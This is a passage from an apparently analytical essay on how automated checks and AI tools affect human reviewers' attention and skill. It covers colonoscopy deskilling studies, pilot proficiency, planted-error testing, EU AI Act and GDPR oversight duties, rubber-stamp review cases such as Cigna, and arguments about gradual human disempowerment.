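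Comments are also an incomplete record of discussion. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021), a commentary on the earlier paper, notes that the researchers could not see email or private messages. A maintainer can study a change closely and write nothing, or leave ten comments about formatting and overlook a serious bug. A drop in comments would be a real loss if reviewers had stopped asking whether a change was a good idea, because a coverage bot cannot answer that. If they had only stopped asking for missing tests, the bot would be flagging those instead.

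In one study, automated checks were associated with more human review. Rahman and Roy (2017), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, analysed about 578,000 automated builds and found that new people were more likely to join a review when the build succeeded. Projects that ran builds frequently also reviewed code more steadily. Reviewers may wait for a change to pass its tests to avoid reading code that is about to change. A pass would then encourage people to start checking, even if it also made them less likely to look for the kinds of error that tests usually find.

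## Whether people lose the skill to check unaided

People can regain their attention within minutes, but rebuilding a weakened skill takes practice. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation removes that practice.

Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about industrial plants. People who run a plant by hand learn how it behaves from the results of their own actions. Once a computer runs it, they mostly watch, and their manual skill and knowledge fade. An experienced operator changes a setting in a few smooth steps, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators,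 which the next generation would not have. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training.

People who take over a task without preparation may do badly at first however skilled they are, so poor performance just after a takeover does not prove that they have lost skill. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A developer who returns to an agent's session after an hour of other work may lack that preparation. Lost skill is the likelier cause if people still do worse than before once they have settled into the task.

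### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now scan the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the software on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

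The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a 95% range for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a decline only in this study.

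Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because their patients changed, rather than because they lost skill. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients could have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. Doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent.

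Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, down from 28.4% before the software arrived, although in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. This drop was not statistically significant. If it was real, either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas even with AI, or there were fewer to find.

Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same figures, which is that randomised trials of AI may exaggerate its benefit. The doctors in such a trial use AI on some days and work without it on others. If using it makes their unaided work worse, the trial compares AI with an artificially low standard.

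Even if the software caused the decline, loss of skill through disuse is an unlikely explanation. The doctors did at least 648 unaided examinations in the second period, so they were still getting practice. A few months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors who had learned to wait for the software's marks might have kept looking the same way on days without it, a bad habit that may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

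Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this change unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is off or misleading. They recommend recording detection rates separately with and without AI, and scheduling practice with the software off. In a published reply, the Polish researchers wrote that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

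In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

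| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days when the software was off) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after its removal) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after its removal) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would also be evidence against a loss of skill, which should be clearest after the AI is removed.

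The Norwegian result does not rule out a modest loss of skill. At the unfavourable end of the 95% range, the experienced doctors' detection rate would have dropped from 28% to about 23%. AI had not raised their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last, and ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

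A Japanese study also found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the other doctors' rates stayed level. Three years is long enough for skills to fade, but doctors could also have improved over that time for unrelated reasons. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the group wrote that the studies of deskilling differ too much for definitive conclusions.

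Testing Bainbridge's worry about the next generation requires evidence on people who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI went on to perform better on quality measures than doctors trained conventionally. But the study compared only six doctors, and it used existing records instead of assigning the training at random.

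### Judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed these items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

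Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 percentage points. Accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in the first session. The paper's abstract gives this drop as "15.3%", which could be misread as a smaller, relative fall (for example, from 70% to about 59% rather than to about 55%).

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* correctly gives the result in percentage points but compares it with "before the study started". The paper's baseline is participants' accuracy at the end of the first session, after they had talked to the chatbot. Their accuracy at the start of each session better measures what they could do without recent help. It fell by 6.8 percentage points over the four weeks, but the drop was not statistically significant.

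Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue contributed to the steeper decline at the end of sessions. Nobody did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom by the third session could also have contributed. Greater trust can't fully explain the decline, because participants became much worse at spotting fake items but no better at recognising real ones. Their ability to tell the two apart (sensitivity, or d′) must therefore have fallen.

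The study provides little evidence about whether people lose a skill through disuse, because discussing twelve news items in a month would not deprive anyone of much practice. It is better evidence that people can receive correct answers with reasons and learn almost nothing from them. MIT News reports that about a quarter of participants still felt they were improving. An automated checker that explains each error it finds may likewise make reviewers feel better trained than they are.

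The chatbot's conversational style may matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at detecting fake items at the start of sessions, and those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to be worse. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis of 21 conversational strategies, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who already reasoned well.

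### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have used automation long enough to get out of practice at flying without it. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who rely on automation retain manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. For instance, a pilot might still steer smoothly but have more trouble tracking the aircraft's position and working out what to do next.

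This fits an earlier review of skill retention by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which found that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. Reviewing code or a benefits decision is almost entirely cognitive, so how well pilots retain their steering skills is probably too encouraging a guide to how well reviewers will retain theirs. A test of only the most visible part of a job could also miss the loss of skill.

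Recent practice may protect a skill better than long experience does. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flight experience or the time since flight school. By analogy, an engineer with twenty years of experience but no recent practice might check commands less well than a junior colleague who reads them every day.

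These studies compared pilots without assigning anyone to practise more or less. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand, or are good at it, may do it more often. The evidence that people lose skills through disuse is still stronger for pilots than for colonoscopists, because the pilots' recent practice differed and the researchers tested the skill directly.

### Rules that require practice

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to an increase in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to include manual flying in regular operations and training. A working group of government and industry representatives made a similar recommendation later that year. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flying. The FAA also had limited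 ability to find out how often pilots flew by hand, and three years after giving its advice, it could not tell whether the advice had had any effect.

Some American rules set a minimum amount of recent practice. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. To stay active, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming the job. All licensed operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

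Working 56 hours a quarter keeps an operator familiar with the plant, but may give little practice at diagnosing faults if nothing goes wrong. Bainbridge noted that managers had tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, and that people can write numbers without noticing what they are. An annual test does measure whether an operator can do the job, but only on a day the operator can prepare for, and a skill could fade after one test and return before the next.

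Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. A crude simulator can teach a plant's basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so training for extreme situations has to teach general problem-solving strategies. The equivalent for reviewers of AI output would be to review some work without the checker, including work that contains unfamiliar kinds of error.

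Practice also has to begin before anyone needs the skill. In an example from Gan and Gan's model, training takes four periods to have an effect and skill fades by a tenth each period, so an organisation must start with 37% more skill than it requires.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and urges employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their knowledge of the work. It also raises the possibility that careless or unskilled approvals will teach the next model to make the errors that reviewers miss, since AI companies commonly train models on human feedback.

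### Testing with planted errors

Reviewers rarely hear about the errors they missed, so ordinary records do not show how skilled they are. An employer can measure their skill by planting known errors in the work they review. For example, a company could mix 40 faulty changes with many sound ones in a team's queue and count how many of the faulty ones the reviewers reject. To measure unaided detection, it would have to turn off the automated checker during the test and count false alarms as well as catches. It would also have to remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before those errors did damage.

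Forty planted errors would give only a rough estimate. If the team caught 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. To have a good chance of noticing a decline from 50% to 40% between two tests, the company would need nearly 400 planted errors in each. A large team could manage that over several months, but a single reviewer could not.

Airport security uses the same method. Software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was not real. Screeners therefore get practice and immediate feedback as well as a score. Bainbridge held that operators develop the necessary knowledge only through use and feedback, which is a reason to expect planted errors to help maintain a skill.

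Good scores on planted threats would not prove that planting them preserves screeners' skill. Screeners might learn to recognise the stock images, or stay more alert because threats appear more often than usual. A more convincing experiment would plant errors for a year in the work given to a randomly chosen half of reviewers, then test all the reviewers without the checker on kinds of error that were never planted.

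Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Employers can largely avoid this problem by telling reviewers which errors were planted, so that reviewers do not blame the AI. Planted errors should still be frequent enough for reviewers to learn from the feedback, which makes errors more common in the test than in ordinary work. Reviewers' scores may therefore overstate how well they normally check.

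### When a skill is not worth keeping

People gave up much of their mental arithmetic when calculators arrived, and few would want to spend hours a week maintaining it. They may likewise not want to maintain some checking skills if a machine does the work reliably. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system. Adenoma detection rose by four percentage points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not. A doctor who turned the software off to keep in practice would be withholding that benefit from patients.

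Suppose doctors turn the software off for a tenth of their examinations. If the software raises detection by four points, this lowers average detection by 0.4 points. Suppose also that the practice prevents a six-point decline in unaided detection, as large as the one in Poland. If unaided skill mattered only when the software was unavailable, the practice would be worthwhile only if outages affected more than about 7% of examinations. Hospitals would probably replace software that failed so often.

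Doctors also need skill while the software is running, because they have to find what it misses. If lost skill lowered detection with AI by just half a point, the benefit of practice would make up for its harm to patients even if the software never went down. Practising on a simulator would avoid that harm, though it would still take up doctors' time.

Reacting to the Polish study, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". That is a fair reply where AI improves overall detection, as it apparently did in the American study. But in Poland, detection with AI was no higher than doctors had achieved alone before AI was introduced.

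A second machine could also take over when the first fails. If two checkers are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both will be unavailable only 0.01% of the time. But two checkers that run in the same data centre may go down together, and two that learned from similar data may miss the same errors while appearing to work normally. A backup from another supplier, built in a different way, would give more protection than a second copy of the same checker.

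How quickly people must respond matters too. Bainbridge thought that failures lasting only seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, require a reliable automatic response, because nobody could work out what was happening in time. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A system can shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Many companies could similarly stop releasing new code when a code checker fails, until it is working again. Pilots have a much stronger reason to stay in practice, because an aircraft has to keep flying.

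Even a company that relies on machines needs some people who can tell whether the machines still work. They have to decide which answers in a test are correct and investigate errors that every checker missed. A small group of experts could do this for a whole company much more cheaply than keeping every reviewer in practice. But there would be too few of them to take over reviewing if the machines failed and the work could not wait.

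## Legal duties of human oversight and how they are met

Some laws require employers to have a person review what an automated system does. An employer can easily show that it appointed a reviewer, but it is much harder to show that the reviewer would notice a mistake. A duty of review may therefore lead to careful checking, or only to signed paperwork.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Software development is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties will not normally apply to a developer like Kai.

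The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The provider can build the means for this into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

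Article 14 also requires the provider to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that reviewers resist it. In Skitka's experiments, reminders to verify did not help, and training about the aid's errors helped only partly. A provider could therefore put a warning about automation bias on every screen with very little effect.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's pairs, who shared a simulated cockpit, did no better than students working alone. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, and a wrong match in their work can do a great deal of harm.

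The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They are otherwise free to organise their own staff.

Neither article sets a maximum caseload, a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is "effective" or when a reviewer understands a system's limits well enough, and that testing for either will be complex. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that company teams point to an organisational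 chart and assume it proves oversight, though a chart can show who has authority over a decision without showing whether that person has ever used it.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

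| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff in learning about AI (AI Act, Article 4) | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties, for systems already in use by then | Apply only if the design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
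| Limits on solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Apply, and have done since 2018 |

The exemption for older systems is broad. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A benefits agency that already uses a scoring system may have until August 2030 to arrange the oversight that Article 26 describes.

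The Omnibus also weakened the one relevant duty that already applied. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff learn about AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company could meet this duty by offering a course, even if its reviewers learned little from it.

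Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus gave more time to comply without fixing the problem. The extra time will help only if the standards are published. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

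### A person in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore protects people's ability to challenge decisions as well as helping to detect errors.

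The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person to the process whether or not that person does anything useful. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that a company can avoid the GDPR's protections merely by setting up a human review department.

European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 stating that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that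 the human involvement was much more than symbolic.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank clerk signs off on the final decision.

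These rulings show that courts can tell real review from a formality, at least when someone brings a case. But the drivers knew they had lost their accounts and had a union to help them sue, whereas a job applicant ranked 400th by software may never learn that a reviewer skipped the file. The courts also looked at how companies made their decisions, not at how many errors their reviewers caught. The protection could also change. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, notes that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

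### Whether people can do what the rules assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best-known case against such rules. It surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Others require a person to make the final decision, as Canada does when federal agencies use high-risk AI. A third group calls for "meaningful" review, the term used in Washington State's facial recognition law.

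Green argues that all of these rules depend on the assumption that people can reliably oversee an algorithm's decisions, which the evidence contradicts. He argues that the rules therefore do harm. They make it acceptable for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes, and they let agencies and software vendors shift responsibility to that person. Public scrutiny that might have stopped the algorithm then eases, while the faults remain.

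A legislature, reassured by a clerk's presence, may stop asking whether the agency should use the software, even if the clerk checks as carefully as ever. This loss of checking occurs at a different level from the one most experiments measure.

The harm done by a rule requiring human review depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 10 of every 100 valid claims, the software alone refuses 15, and the software with a hurried reviewer refuses 13. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, the reviewer prevents two wrong refusals. If the agency could buy it only because the law accepts a reviewer as a safeguard, the rule leads to three more wrong refusals than officials would have made alone. Green's survey covers policy texts, so it cannot show which case is more common.

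His claim about human ability is also too general. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed most wrong instructions, so independent information is not enough by itself. The hotline staff were also experienced and had been deciding which calls to investigate since before the score existed.

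Officials can also fail by disregarding advice that would have improved their decisions. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared decisions before and after the law and found that bail practice changed significantly at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. A high override rate therefore does not prove good oversight, because judges who ignore the score will often disagree with it, whether it is right or wrong.

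Green wants governments to keep human review rather than leave decisions to software. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. An agency with a hotline like Allegheny's might pass this test, but an organisational chart alone would not be enough evidence.

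### Blame, authority and time

A reviewer who cannot prevent an error may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, because they thought there was too much water in the system when there was too little. She points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, and a presidential commission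 wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", although it also described systemic problems.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Official investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

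The driver had some control because she could have watched the road, so she fits the idea of a crumple zone less well than the operators at Three Mile Island. But the case shows how a duty to supervise can divide responsibility badly. Uber decided how many people sat in the car and whether anyone reviewed recordings of their behavior, yet only the driver, who had the least influence over those decisions, was convicted.

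Fear of blame could make reviewers more careful, as the precaution model predicts, but only if spending longer on a case helps them catch errors. A reviewer who has 90 seconds per case and sees only a score can do little to reduce errors, but can still reduce the risk of punishment, for instance by always following the software or ticking every box on the form. Holding such a reviewer liable would improve the paperwork without reducing mistakes.

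Defenders of oversight duties can reply that this is an argument for using the law to give reviewers what they need. Someone who checks voluntarily has to take time from other work and may annoy a manager by causing delays. Article 26 requires the deployer to provide competent people, authority and support. A welfare official who wants to stop a decision could then point to a legal duty instead of a personal objection. Green's own diagnosis partly supports this reply. The Ford School (2025), the policy school where he teaches, quotes him telling the Financial Times that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. If lack of time is partly why people fail, a law that ensured they had enough time would remove part of the problem.

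Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to give human reviewers "necessary support" but doesn't define it. A deployer can claim to have met this duty while assigning each reviewer 300 cases per eight-hour day, or 96 seconds per case. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 protects a reviewer from dismissal for overriding the system too often. The duty may become more demanding, since a regulator could interpret "support" to include a limit on caseloads, and the Commission still has to issue guidelines on Article 26.

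Overseers need ability as well as time and authority. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, object that current rules assume people can oversee AI but provide no way for them to learn how. They want schools and professional training to teach it. Their proposal is theoretical and they have not tested it, but the weakening of Article 4 makes their objection more pressing.

### Approval as a formality

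A Polish case shows how little human review a formal decision can involve. In 2014, Polish job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

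Staff overrode the software only once in 170 cases, but experienced counsellors who had met the person probably had grounds to disagree more often, because the software relied on a short questionnaire. The software could still have been nearly always right, and nobody can calculate how many errors staff missed, because there was no independent record of which category each person belonged in. Observers' reasons for the low override rate included lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to superiors. A legal duty of oversight would have to remove these obstacles, which permission to override did not do.

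Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At the insurer Cigna, software compared claims with a list of approved combinations of tests and diagnoses, and company doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), journalists at ProPublica, obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, whereas one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the system was a way to speed up payment for routine procedures.

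Research on industrial safety helps explain why organisations keep up procedures like these. In *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed studies of safety rules and described two views of them. In the first, experts write the rules and any departure is a violation. In the second, rules are a resource that skilled people adapt to situations the experts did not foresee. Hale and Borys want organisations to combine the two by monitoring how people use a rule and revising or scrapping it with their help. A company that counts completed review forms is following only the first view, and it will not learn whether its reviewers fill in the form before opening the case.

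In "Safety clutter", Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) describe work that people do in the name of safety but that does not make operations safer. This clutter builds up when organisations duplicate checks, apply a procedure designed for dangerous work to everything, or specify a task in needless detail. Procedures are also easier to add than to remove, because nobody wants to be responsible for dropping a safety measure just before an accident. Clutter in AI review would annoy reviewers and leave them less time for checking. If a reviewer has six minutes for a case and a form takes two, a third of that time is lost.

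In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from past disasters to AI and warn against treating risk management as an end in itself. They count much of the current auditing and documentation of AI models among rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. In an older example, from Three Mile Island, workers had instructions to test valves and record the tests in a way that cut corners to save time and money, according to Elish. Two days before the accident, someone left valves closed after a routine test, which blocked the backup water supply.

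Some paperwork is useful, however. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", because many items on them come from fatal accidents. A checklist prompts a pilot to check whether a particular switch is in the right position. A form asking whether reviewers have "considered the AI's limitations" gives them nothing specific to check, and they will answer yes in every case. A useful record of review should be able to show that the review was poor. Time spent per case and override rates can sometimes show this, as they did at Cigna, and results on planted errors can show it much better.

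### Displaced, formalised or created

A legal duty could displace people's existing habit of checking, formalize checking that was already weak, or create checking where none existed.

The documented cases mostly fit the second description. Polish staff could change the software's result but almost never did, and Cigna's doctors took about a second to sign each case. But failures like these are more likely to reach journalists and courts than careful reviews are. The cases show that a formal duty can coexist with almost no checking, but they don't establish that this is the usual result.

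There is less evidence that legal duties have led people to check AI. The Amsterdam ruling gave companies a reason to carry out genuine reviews, but no one has measured whether they did. Staff at the Allegheny hotline caught some of the software's errors, but this was part of a job they already had.

No study has clearly shown that a duty of oversight makes people check less, either. Control aversion could have this effect, most obviously among professionals who used to decide for themselves how closely to look. Staff in Poland may well have exercised more judgement before 2014, but the software and the right to override it were introduced together, and the software is the more likely cause of any decline. The Kentucky and Allegheny studies compare decisions before and after a risk score was introduced or made compulsory, rather than before and after a duty of oversight. No study appears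 to have measured how many of an algorithm's errors people caught before and after they were given a duty to review it.

The delay to the AI Act gives researchers time to test whether its oversight duties change how many errors human reviewers catch. They could plant known errors in the work that reviewers check during 2027, and repeat the test a year or two after the duties take effect that December, both at companies the duties cover and at companies whose older systems remain exempt. If detection changed only where the duties applied, a fall would mean the law had displaced checking, and a rise would mean it had added some. If detection stayed the same while the number of forms grew, the law would have added paperwork. Companies can keep an old design to stay exempt, so the two groups may differ from the outset. Researchers would therefore need to take the first measurements before 2 December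 2027, since they could not reconstruct them later from organisational charts.

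## From weaker checking to human disempowerment

If reviewers at one company stop reading files, its customers suffer, but the company can usually fix the problem. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a loss that people would no longer have enough influence to reverse. Weaker checking might contribute to such a loss, but only through several further steps, for which the evidence is uneven.

### Why institutions have served people

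Large institutions give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need human work and cooperation to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

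In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn mostly by doing work that firms need. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and consumers would have less influence over what firms produce.

Governments similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have extended schooling and political rights partly to get them. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position. Ideas have also always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and spread ideas themselves would weaken that limit.

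Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state's attempt to correct a failing economy could backfire. If people lost their wages and the government supported them with taxes on AI companies, the government would gain economic power over them. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A loss in one area would then make losses in the others more likely.

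The example of government support resembles the worry about safeguards, because in both cases a remedy for one weakness leaves people dependent on something else. But Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that safeguards make people check less. That version of the argument needs four premises:

- Safeguards reduce human checking.
- The checking that people give up is the kind that protects human influence.
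- Nothing else takes its place.
- The loss causes further losses, so it keeps growing instead of levelling off.

If any one of these four premises were false, weaker checking could still do a good deal of harm, but it would not lead to lasting disempowerment by this route. Someone who gave each premise a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all four are true at about 13%.

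### Whether safeguards are the cause

There is reasonable evidence that individuals check less when they share work with a machine, but much less evidence that adding a safeguard to an AI they already use reduces their checking. Nobody has measured the effect on a whole institution.

Human checking may also decline without any new safeguard. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while supervising plans, reasoning and actions that the agent produces faster than anyone can read them. The user develops approval fatigue and gradually loses both the skill to judge the agent and a sense of what it is doing. This is a position paper that draws on existing research and includes no user tests of its own.

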